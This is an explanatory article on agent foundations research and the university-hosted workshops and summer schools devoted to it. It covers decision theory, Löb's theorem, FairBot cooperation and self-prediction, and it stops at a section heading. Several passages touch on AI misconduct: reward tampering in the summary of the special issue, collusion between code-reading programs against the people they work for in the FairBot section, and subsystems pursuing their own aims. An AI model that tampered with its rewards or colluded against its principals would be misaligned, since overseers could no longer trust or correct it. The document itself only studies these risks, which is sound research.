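# Agent foundations workshops and summer schools held with universities

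## What is agent foundations, and when does a meeting count as academically hosted?

Agent foundations is formal and conceptual research on agency, reasoning and decision, meant to help people understand and align advanced AI. An agent here is anything that pursues goals by choosing actions, such as a person, a chess program or, perhaps one day, a machine that reasons better than either. Aligning such a machine means building it so that it reliably pursues goals that are good for people.

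Agent foundations began as a research programme that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced in December 2014. The name came later, when MIRI retitled its overview paper in 2016 to distinguish this work from a second agenda on machine learning systems, according to a note it added to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The subject has since widened. The call for a conference in Pittsburgh, *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU*, lists decision theory and logic alongside game theory, the theory of abstraction and bounded rationality (rational choice under limits on information, time and computation).

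Much of this work developed outside universities, but since 2015 some of the field's meetings have been held with universities, in Cambridge, Munich, Canberra, Prague, Pittsburgh and Sydney.

### Why start from theory?

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made the founding case for agent foundations in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. In one of their examples, the researchers Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. Nobody had thought of this solution, and a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed it. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that even extensive testing is not enough for a system cleverer than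 its designers, because it may find strategies that the testers did not anticipate.

They also wanted a formal understanding of the problem the system is supposed to solve, and of why this particular system should solve it. The second has to wait until the system exists, but they thought work on the first could begin at once. They compared it to computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No machine can build the whole tree, but the description makes clear what a practical chess program is approximating. Edgar Allan Poe, who lacked that idea, argued in 1836 that no mere mechanism could play chess.

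Soares and Fallenstein granted that engineering has often advanced ahead of theory, but argued that it should not do so where mistakes can kill people. In AI it did so anyway. When the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute took up the subject in 2025, its programme, *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, still described our understanding of what neural networks do as limited. A sceptic can fairly reply that powerful AI evidently did not need the theory, but the founders cared about whether safe AI needs it.

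### Agents that are part of their world

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already devised a mathematical theory of an ideal agent, called AIXI. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. It drops the programs that contradict its observations and picks the action with the highest expected reward over the rest. But AIXI acts on the world from outside, through a fixed channel, and no program can compute it, so it cannot appear in any of the worlds it considers.

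*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains what is missing with two cartoon figures. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy is an embedded agent. She is part of the world she reasons about and is trying to change, so she has to model herself with limited resources.

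Demski and Garrabrant sorted Emmy's difficulties into four subproblems, with a warning that they are entangled:

- **Decision theory.** Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and look for the best input. Emmy has no such function. Her choice is one more fact about the world, and she will only ever make one choice, so it is unclear what it means for that choice to be better than the others.
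- **Embedded world-models.** Standard Bayesian reasoning starts with a collection of complete hypotheses about the world and rules them out as evidence comes in. Emmy is smaller than her world and cannot store even one.
- **Robust delegation.** She can improve herself or build a successor, and she needs grounds for trusting a mind more intelligent than her own.
- **Subsystem alignment.** She consists of parts, and a part may start working towards an aim of its own. A subsystem that she sets to making money may come up with plans that make money and ruin everything else.

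Decision theory runs into trouble even when the choice is trivial and the agent's procedure looks foolproof. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The agent is a program that can read its own source code and is designed only to maximize its money. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

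Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If a proof of P exists, the agent finds it and takes the five. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second, because in logic a conditional counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, and the agent did not take the ten. A proof of P would therefore make P true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, one can prove P. So the proof exists, and an agent with enough time to search will find it and take the smaller bill. Demski and Garrabrant note that more thinking does not fix the error. The agent needs a sound way to reason about what would happen if it took an action it can prove it won't take.

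### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers had been arguing about a related puzzle since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a problem he named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. You face two boxes, a transparent one holding 1,000 dollars and an opaque one. You may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already guessed your choice, and put 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box only if the guess was that you would leave the transparent one. Nothing you do now will change what is in the boxes.

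| Your choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | 1,000,000 dollars | 0 dollars |
| Both boxes | 1,001,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |

Evidential decision theory ranks an act by what the act would be evidence for. It weights each possible state of the world by its probability given that you have done the act. Taking one box is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. The expected payoff of taking both is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000, as Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) works out, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box.

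Causal decision theory ranks an act by what it would cause. Your choice cannot change a prediction that has already been made, so the probability that the million is there is the same whichever way you choose. If q is your credence (your degree of belief) that the box is full, taking one box is worth q × 1,000,000 dollars and taking both is worth q × 1,000,000 + 1,000 dollars. Taking both is worth exactly 1,000 dollars more for any value of q, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

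One-boxers point out that they end up rich. The usual reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer would still have done better by taking both boxes. Evidential reasoning has its own difficult case, in which a lesion causes both a fondness for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The evidential reasoner gives up smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion, although quitting has no effect on the lesion.

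Newcomb's problem matters to people building AI partly because the predictor can be far from perfect. With these payoffs, the evidential calculation favours one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. Software is also easier to predict than people are, since others can read it and copy it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of an AI whose programmers understand it well enough to predict, nine times in ten, whether it will cooperate with them. The paper also describes a blackmailer who can predict a stock-trading AI and has a virus that will cost it 150 million dollars unless it pays 100 million. Once the virus is out, a causal reasoner pays, because 100 million is less than 150 million. The blackmailer can foresee this and so releases the virus, but would have had no reason to if the AI were the sort that refuses to pay.

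A defender of causal decision theory has a good answer to some of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate in advance a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is still irrational when the moment comes. That distinction may seem like hair-splitting when applied to a person, but it matters to a programmer, whose job is mostly to choose the disposition. A causal decision theorist could write a one-boxing program as long as the prediction is made after the program is written. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether a decision theory is for judging acts or designing agents.

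Yudkowsky and Soares, both of MIRI, rejected the two standard theories in favour of functional decision theory. In this theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function that the predictor's model of the agent also computes, and it picks the output that leads to the best result. Such an agent takes one box and, in the lesion case, smokes. This put MIRI at odds with most specialists. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 39% of respondents favoured two boxes and 31% one. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that among the 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one.

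### Work done outside departments

MIRI's researchers published much of their work as technical reports and as posts on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and the linked Alignment Forum, which is for alignment research. This was so common that the Alignment Forum's *Agent Foundations* page, which sets out the field's basic confusions, draws mostly on *Embedded Agency* and calls it a "post/paper". A mathematician who follows the journals would have been unlikely to come across such work, and even one who did would have struggled to justify a grant or a thesis based on forum posts.

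Soares and Fallenstein restricted their agenda to what they called uncrowded domains. They left out program verification, the mathematical checking of software, mainly because an active community was already studying it. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but it steers the field away from topics academics already study, where they could most easily join in.

Agent foundations researchers did have some contact with academia. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* cites several decades of academic philosophy, and a 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence accepted a shorter version. But the citations don't show that philosophers read the researchers' work. Decision theory was the obvious subject for an exchange between the two groups, since both already knew the problems and disagreed about the answers.

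### Four degrees of hosting

A meeting is academically hosted if a university or research institute supplies organisers, rooms, money or its name. Any one of these is enough, so the definition covers meetings with very different levels of host involvement. It excludes an early AI Safety Camp in Prague, which had "no university backing" according to a comment under *Human Aligned AI Summer School*.

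Faculty can host a meeting by organising it and inviting the participants, which puts their own time and reputation behind it. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price were the local organisers of a Cambridge philosophy conference with MIRI in May 2015. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced the conference in *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence (Workshop)*.

*A university research group runs the event.* The organisers have university posts, but their group may already belong to the alignment community. An example is Prague's Human-aligned AI Summer School. Privacy Salon's *Human-aligned AI Summer School* places it at Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study, where Jan Kulveit leads an alignment group.

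*An outside body uses a campus.* The programme and participants come from outside the university. For example, Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, chose Carnegie Mellon University for the March 2026 conference it announced in *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*.

A mathematics institute can host agent foundations as part of its own scientific programme, as the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute did for six weeks in late 2025.

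The order is not a strict ranking, since an institute's programme may well reach more mathematicians than a philosophy faculty can. The campus arrangement reveals the least about academic opinion, because a university can lend a lecture room without anyone in the relevant department having a view on the meeting.

### What would count as evidence

To tell whether the academic setting brought in more mathematicians, one would look for people who would not have entered the field without the event. The organisers in Sydney assumed that such people exist, writing that many mathematicians want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point". High attendance does not confirm this, because the attendees may have been reading the Alignment Forum for years. Better evidence would be a mathematician with no earlier tie to alignment who attends, later publishes or takes a job in the field, and attributes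 the change to the meeting. A comparison, for instance between accepted applicants and similar ones who were turned away, would be stronger still. Even that would measure the effect of the meeting rather than the university, since the same person might have come just as readily to a hotel in Berkeley. To credit the university, one would want to compare similar programmes on and off campus, or at least hear from participants that they came because of the host. The numbers will be small, since Iliad planned its 2026 conference for about 35 people, and two or three such recruits would be a respectable result.

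Did hosting make the work more credible to outsiders? Here, work is credible to the extent that researchers outside the alignment community are willing to read, review, cite, fund or join it. Evidence would include papers in refereed journals, citations by people with no stake in the field, grants from ordinary academic funders, and departments that choose to host again. A hostile review also counts, because the reviewer took the work seriously enough to read it.

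It is hard to tell whether academically hosted meetings cause credibility and outside attention. Academics who offer to host probably already found the work interesting, in which case the credibility came before the meeting. Interest in AI safety also grew enormously between 2015 and 2026 for reasons unrelated to conferences, so some outside attention would have come anyway. The most useful evidence is therefore something that links a particular meeting to a particular outsider, such as a paper that began as a talk there or a collaboration between people who first met there.

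## What came of the meetings between AI theorists and philosophers, 2015 to 2021?

From 13 to 19 May 2015, philosophers and AI researchers met at Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy to discuss self-prediction. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had announced a conference on the problems agents face when their confidence about what they will decide affects how they decide. How likely you think you are to take an umbrella normally has no bearing on whether you should take one, but this kind of confidence may affect the decisions of someone facing Newcomb's problem or a program that can read its own source code.

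Cambridge philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price were the conference's lead organisers, with MIRI and CSER as partners. MIRI helped pay for it, as did two British philosophy charities, the Analysis Trust and the Mind Association. The programme from Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy, *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence Conference*, lists 20 speakers, most with about two hours each, and opens with a tutorial for people new to decision theory.

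Afterwards MIRI counted at least six talks that dealt directly with its research agenda. Its own staff gave three of them. Nate Soares spoke on what it means for an AI to consider "what if?" questions, Benja Fallenstein on how a self-improving agent can reason reliably, and Patrick LaVictoire on decision theory and the logic of provability. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, a MIRI research associate, and Vladimir Slepnev of Google, who had attended a MIRI workshop, each gave one. The sixth talk MIRI counted was a public lecture on the long-term future of AI by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley.

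Most of the other speakers were philosophers, including prominent decision theorists such as James Joyce and Alan Hájek. The organisers aimed to bring together philosophy and computer science and did not mention mathematics, so the conference is a poor test of whether universities attract mathematicians.

That autumn, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Andrew Critch ran a more mathematical seminar at UC Berkeley on Tuesday evenings, called "Provability, Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence". According to the announcement, MIRI's *PDTAI*, they wanted to know how an agent should behave if it comes across a proof about its own behaviour, or if it can create new agents to replace it. LaVictoire had covered some of the same topics in Cambridge, with programs that decide what to do by looking for proofs about one another.

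### Why two FairBots cooperate

These programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 each | 0 for you, 3 for the other |
| You defect | 3 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

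In the prisoner's dilemma, you get one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. But suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code before moving.

In the 1980s two game theorists, J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee, each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Nobody can take advantage of such a program, but two copies will defect against each other if someone adds a comment to one copy's code or rewrites it in another language. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

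*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that avoids both problems. FairBot looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs do. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

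Two FairBots cooperate when they play each other. Critch had seen people ask dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had. It seems that both programs should defect, because each waits for a proof that the other will cooperate and neither has an instruction to move first.

In fact they cooperate. Call the two programs FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates", and write □A for "there is a proof of A in Peano arithmetic". The proof runs as follows:

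1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 does. This follows from its code, so arithmetic proves □A → B. Likewise, arithmetic proves □B → A.
2. Putting these together, if A and B both have proofs, then A and B are both true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. Any proof of the joint statement "A and B" gives a proof of A and a proof of B: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. From steps 2 and 3, a proof of "A and B" would make "A and B" true: □(A and B) → (A and B).
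5. Löb's theorem applies to any statement for which arithmetic proves what step 4 proves here. It follows that arithmetic proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it was looking for, and cooperates.

The same theorem led the agent choosing between two banknotes to take the five. Here it helps the agents, because FairBot cooperates when it proves that its opponent will cooperate.

The same argument does not prove mutual defection. It fails at step 1 because FairBot acts only on proofs of cooperation, so a proof of defection would not cause it to defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) considers the reverse design, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Although this program sounds more trusting than FairBot, it defects against a copy of itself when it has enough room to search for proofs,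 because Löb's theorem guarantees that it will find a proof that the copy will defect.

The FairBot result does not require the programs to be copies, or even to use the same axioms, as long as their systems have enough in common for the proof to work. It does require each program to have access to the code that the other will really run. This is a strong assumption, since most negotiators know much less about each other. FairBot is also safe from exploitation only if arithmetic never proves anything false about what programs do, an assumption few mathematicians doubt.

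The original argument also lets FairBot search through proofs of any length. Critch removed this assumption in 2016, a few months after the Berkeley seminar began. His FairBot gives up once it has checked every proof of up to k characters, and he showed that two such programs cooperate if k is large enough. It is still unclear how large k must be, and Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists finding an explicit threshold among its open problems for mathematicians. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a computer-checked version of the theory of these limited programs. Researchers on multi-agent systems still use the argument. For example, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives it again.

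FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 where it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to fix this. PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Showing that FairBot passes this test means ruling out any proof that the constant defector cooperates, which requires knowing that arithmetic is consistent. Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot runs the extra test with consistency added as an axiom. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

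Critch thought results like these showed that causal decision theory was inadequate for programs that read one another's code. A program benefits from being cooperative because its opponent reads its code before the program produces its decision. A causal decision theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that whoever writes the program can choose FairBot on ordinary causal grounds.

We may not want machines to be good at this, either. Levine points out that programs that can read each other could also collude against the people they work for. In a rival approach, a program simulates its opponent but occasionally acts without simulating, which prevents an endless regress. Its supporters consider it more robust than relying on Löb's theorem.

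All of this work began outside Cambridge. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, LaVictoire traces the FairBot paper to a MIRI workshop in April 2013 and to ideas on LessWrong. An unpublished draft by Slepnev gave the first proof that two FairBots cooperate. The university conference gave LaVictoire and Slepnev an audience of decision theorists.

### Can you have a credence about what you are about to do?

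FairBot makes predictions about its opponent, but many of the philosophers in Cambridge were more interested in whether an agent can make predictions about itself. For example, can someone who is still deciding between red and white wine rationally be 70% confident that they will order red?

Wolfgang Spohn thought in 1977 that almost anyone would find it absurd to say that a deliberating agent has credences in the acts it is choosing between. Isaac Levi later argued against such credences too, under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Whether agents have them matters for evidential decision theory, because the usual formula for the probability of an outcome given an act divides by the probability of the act, and so can't be applied if the agent has no credence in the act.

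The main argument against such credences is about betting. Decision theorists have often measured a credence by the price someone would pay for a bet. If 70 cents is your fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, your credence in rain is 0.7. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show why this fails for a bet on your own present choice. To put numbers on their argument, suppose red wine is worth 5 dollars more to you than white, and someone offers you a ticket that pays 1 dollar if you order red. The ticket costs c dollars. Compared with ordering white and buying no ticket, your gains are:

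| | Buy the ticket | Don't buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Order red | 6 − c dollars | 5 dollars |
| Order white | −c dollars | 0 dollars |

You should order red, and buy a ticket that pays a dollar if you do at any price below a dollar. This calculation doesn't use your credence that you will order red. A ticket that pays a dollar if you order white is worthless, because you would have to give up 5 dollars' worth of wine to win it. Levi concluded that the fair price of such a bet is a dollar for the option you prefer and nothing for the other. If a credence just is a betting price, you cannot be 70% confident that you will order red.

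Hájek argued the other side in Cambridge on 18 May, in a talk called "Deliberation welcomes prediction", and later published a paper with the same title. In a footnote, he thanks the Cambridge audience and several others. He accepts that the bets behave strangely but blames the practice of equating credences with betting prices. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would be much less confident, and he pictures himself pounding his pillow at five in the morning. The bet would then interfere with the confidence it was supposed to measure. Wlodek Rabinowicz, another speaker at the conference, had made much the same reply in 2002.

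I find this reply convincing against the betting argument. It doesn't show that credences about one's own acts make sense, only that betting prices are the wrong way to look for them. Hájek therefore offers several reasons to think that they do:

- While you deliberate you are uncertain what you will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty.
- You can compare your options. You are more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol.
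- Banning the credences spreads to other subjects. Suppose Hájek is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will worry.
- You know more about your own inclinations than onlookers do. It would be odd if they could assign a probability to your choice and you couldn't.

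Another of Levi's arguments resembles the problem of the two banknotes. Suppose a rational agent has credences about its own choice and is certain it will choose rationally. Then it regards every irrational option as impossible, so its principles of choice have nothing left to rule out. Levi thought we should avoid this by denying that the agent has credences about its choice. Hájek replies that nobody has enough evidence to be certain of their own rationality. Even an agent that was certain might not yet have worked out which option was rational. If it could see the answer at once, it would have no reason to deliberate. Hájek's reply seems right, and it applies especially well to an embedded agent.

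Price had defended the opposite view, but at the Cambridge conference he suggested as a compromise that a deliberating agent may have credences about its choice, but "muted" ones that don't guide the decision as credences normally would. Hájek replied in his paper that a muted credence is still a credence, so Price had retreated from his original claim. He added that if we identify a credence by what it does, it is hard to say what a muted one is.

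Price and his Cambridge colleague Yang Liu worked out a fuller reply, which they presented at a workshop that CSER helped to fund and recorded in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision Theory, and Severe Uncertainty*. The published version, *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019), first addresses Hájek's complaint that credences would have to vanish when you start deliberating and reappear when you finish. Liu and Price imagine a detective, Marple, who was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something new, and she is now thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% sure, and she hasn't yet arrived at a new figure. Anyone who takes time to think will have gaps like this, so they are no special objection to Levi's view.

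Liu and Price's main argument concerns how we know our own minds. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your beliefs. The philosopher Richard Moran calls this transparency: from your own point of view, a question about your present belief becomes a question about the world. Liu and Price think the same happens with action. They imagine the owner of a bed and breakfast asking whether you will have toast, and also whether you expect to order it today. While you are still deciding, you can only answer the second question by answering the first. You learn what you will do by making up your mind, so you can't predict it from evidence as an onlooker would.

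But Liu and Price concede that some agents can have credences about their own choices even while they deliberate. Suppose you carry a phone that constantly estimates what you are about to do. If we count you and the phone together as one agent, that agent has such credences. Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about what to call an agent, a credence or a deliberation. Joyce, for instance, treats a half-formed intention as a kind of belief, and so considers himself an opponent of Levi. Yet Joyce agrees that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should".

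Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, takes a position in between. She considers someone who has kept 30% of their past exercise resolutions and is wondering whether to train for a marathon. She compares them with a runner who will certainly train but has a 30% chance of getting a place in the race through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the runners themselves should think about the two cases differently, because sticking to the training is up to them and winning the lottery isn't. For Vavova, the 30% figure might be a good reason for the first runner to train with friends, but it shouldn't settle whether to try.

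I think the concession about the phone is the most important part of this exchange for someone designing a machine. A programmer can give a machine a running estimate of its own next action, but deciding what the machine should do with that estimate is harder. Levi and Joyce agree that the machine should not treat a high estimate as a reason to act.

An agent's credences about what it will choose may still have a use, as in a model of deliberation by the philosopher Brian Skyrms that Hájek cites. The agent begins undecided, with some credence in each option, and uses those credences to calculate how good the options are. It then raises its credence in the options that look better than its present state of indecision, and repeats both steps until it settles on a choice. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) builds on this picture of deliberation as a process.

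This debate has a clearer link to the 2015 conference than most academic work has to a meeting. Hájek thanks the conference audience and replies in print to something Price said there, and Liu and Price reply to Hájek. But the debate is among philosophers and began decades earlier. Hájek's reference list contains nothing by the five speakers with ties to MIRI, although their programs run into closely related problems.

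### From one conference to a series

In 2017 Liu, Price and Stephan Hartmann of LMU Munich started a series of workshops, Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence. Two Cambridge centres, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, ran it with the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy. MIRI was no longer an organiser. According to DECISION-AI's announcement of the first workshop, *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the aim was to build a community and identify useful research where decision theory and AI meet. The workshop took place at Trinity College, Cambridge, from 28 to 31 July, and registration closed because the venue was full.

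Five of the ten talks were on subjects close to agent foundations. Joseph Halpern, who had also spoken in 2015, discussed two ways of modelling an agent's computational limits. One treats the agent as choosing a program and penalizes it for the program's complexity or running time. The other puts no penalty on thinking but limits the agent to a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. Pedro Ortega of Google DeepMind and Thomas Icard of Stanford also spoke on bounded rationality.

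Ramana Kumar, presenting joint work with Daniel Kokotajlo, told decision theorists that they could work on two different projects. One was to find the norms of good reasoning about means and ends, and the other was to work out which decision procedures to install in AI systems, institutions and people. He said that causal and evidential decision theory were clearly not good procedures to install, whatever their merits as norms. This was close to MIRI's position, and he framed it as a project philosophers could work on.

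Others at the workshop were less sure that there was one. R. A. Briggs argued that real cases in which the decision theories disagree are rare, and that describing the problem differently can often deal with them. This is a serious point for humans, but it seems weaker for software, which is easier to predict. Ulrike Hahn, a psychologist, discussed several reasons why decision theory might have little relevance to the future of AI. The organisers deserve credit for inviting such criticism.

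The second workshop, in Munich on 27 and 28 July 2018, covered a wider range of subjects. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the organisers wanted to connect decision theory with fields such as quantum information theory, social network analysis and causal inference. Johannes Treutlein spoke on how the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems differs between humans and machines, and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind spoke on goal alignment in machines that learn from rewards. Spohn, whose 1977 paper had helped start the argument about self-prediction, spoke on equilibria in games. Other talks covered machine learning and justice, representing moral judgments, and machine learning and physics.

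The third workshop was held with the Australian National University's Humanising Machine Intelligence project in Canberra on 26 and 27 August 2019. It was by invitation only. CSER's page, *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence III*, lists nine speakers but not the titles of their talks, so the subject can only be inferred from who spoke. The speakers included Joyce, who had also spoken in 2015, Annette Zimmermann, a political philosopher, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher. Hájek was now one of the organisers.

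The organisers cancelled a fourth workshop, planned for August 2020 at Peking University, because of Covid. In 2021 Liu, Hartmann and Price edited a special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese*. Some of its seven papers came from talks in the series and others from an open call.

### Who took part, and how the subjects changed

Who belongs to the alignment community is partly a matter of judgement. The table below counts people as members if they had ties to an alignment organisation or had done research on alignment, or on decision theory for AI with alignment as the aim. It shows borderline cases separately.

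| Event | Speakers or authors | From the alignment community | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge 2015 | 20 | 5: Armstrong, Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Slepnev, Soares | Russell |
| Cambridge 2017 | 10 | 1: Kumar | Ortega |
| Munich 2018 | 11 | 2: Everitt, Treutlein | Zoe Cremer |
| Canberra 2019 | 9 | None | Tom Dietterich |
| *Synthese* 2021 | 13 | 4: Everitt, Kumar, Victoria Krakovna, Caspar Oesterheld | Marcus Hutter |

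The alignment community supplied a quarter of the speakers in 2015, but only three of the 30 at the next three workshops. None of the five from 2015 spoke again. This can be read as partly a failure to keep the two groups talking and partly a success in finding people outside alignment who were willing to discuss the future of AI. Most of the newcomers spoke about their existing specialities, as one would expect at a first meeting, and the series didn't last long enough to show whether many of them would have moved beyond those.

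The subjects changed as well. Provability, which was central to MIRI's contribution in 2015, doesn't appear in any of the titles for 2017 or 2018. About half of the 2017 talks were on agent foundations in the broad sense. Of the nine Munich talks with titles, about three were on agent foundations and roughly four were on ethics or the social effects of AI. The speakers in Canberra suggest a further move in that direction, but without titles we can't count the talks by subject.

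The special issue partly reversed this. DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory and the Future of AI* (2021) summarises its seven papers, three of which directly address problems that matter to agent foundations. Oesterheld took up the kind of work Kumar had asked decision theorists to do by studying which decision theory an AI follows if its goal is to get the highest score from an overseer. The AI uses one theory to choose its action, and the overseer may use another to judge how good the action was. Oesterheld showed which of the two describes the AI's behaviour in which situations.

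Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna wrote about reward tampering, in which a machine that learns from rewards interferes with the process that produces them, as a student might alter grades instead of studying. They described two kinds, tampering with the function that calculates the reward and tampering with the information that goes into it, and gave design principles that remove the incentive for each.

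In his paper, Kenny Easwaran classified Newcomb problems by their payoffs and by the causal structure that links the choice to the prediction. He classified decision theories by the point in that structure at which the agent intervenes under each theory. His talk at the 2015 Cambridge conference was called "Towards a classification of Newcomb-style problems", so the project seems to have taken six years to go from a talk to publication in the special issue. Two other papers grew out of talks at the 2017 workshop. Reuben Stern wrote on whether causes must come before their effects, and Jiji Zhang and two co-authors wrote on how to interpret the probabilities in a causal model.

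All of these last five authors and teams except Oesterheld used causal models, which represent what affects what as a diagram of arrows. Philosophers of science and many machine learning researchers already knew these models well. Provability logic is harder for a newcomer to learn, and fewer philosophers work on it. I suspect this difference partly explains why the meetings produced papers on causation and none on FairBot.

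The series did reasonably well at producing research for three short workshops. It left papers that can be traced to particular talks, and at least two of the seven came from people working on alignment. But the participants might have written the papers anyway. Easwaran and Stern, for example, were already working on closely related questions when they came to Cambridge in 2015.

In their introduction to the special issue, the editors mentioned the cancelled meeting in Beijing and promised, "We will be back!" There is no sign that the meetings resumed. In June 2026 the home page of the series, DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the Beijing workshop as the latest meeting and "Special Issue I" as the only publication.

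## What does the Prague summer school teach, and how much of it is agent foundations?

The Human-aligned AI Summer School in Prague has lasted longer than the decision theory workshops, which stopped after three editions. It began in 2018, and its organisers scheduled the sixth edition for July 2026. Its speakers teach people who want to learn about alignment, while those in Cambridge and Munich mostly addressed other specialists.

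The idea for the summer school came from outside the universities, from the Czech Association for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In its strategy for 2018, the association wrote that AI safety was a young field with few institutions, so most beginners had to learn the basics without textbooks or teachers. It proposed a summer school to help people with a general quantitative education, in subjects such as mathematics, computer science and philosophy, get into research faster. Prague was a good location because a conference there cost much less than in Berlin or London.

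The association had already looked for an academic host in 2017, when it planned an AI safety workshop on academic premises with speakers from both mainstream machine learning and AI safety. Some senior researchers were interested, but they were usually too busy with their own grants and research groups, and the organisers moved on to another project.

### What did Charles University contribute?

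The first school ran from 2 to 5 August 2018. Daniel Filan, a researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, spoke to about 30 students there, according to CHAI (2018). A second school followed, then a third from 4 to 7 August 2022. The fourth ran from 17 to 20 July 2024 and the fifth from 22 to 25 July 2025. The sixth was scheduled for 13 to 16 July 2026.

Charles University's role in the first edition is unclear. Linda Linsefors, who co-founded the research retreat AI Safety Camp, named the Czech association as the school's organiser. A commenter implied that the school had university backing but didn't describe it.

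The school's link to Charles University is clearer in later years. An undated Privacy Salon listing, whose wording matches the 2022 edition, places the school at the Center for Theoretical Study. Jan Kulveit, whose Alignment of Complex Systems group is at the centre, came there from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to PAIR, a camp he directed in 2023 and 2024. He also taught at the 2025 school, where seven of the ten speakers had a university affiliation but only he was from Charles University.

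The university therefore seems to have supplied a location and at least one member of staff. None of the announcements mentions funding from the university. In 2018 a foreign donor was paying for the association's full-time coordinator, and the association estimated that all its projects for the year, including the school, would cost 500,000 Czech crowns. In 2025 the organisers had some money to support participants but did not name the source.

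### A school and a camp

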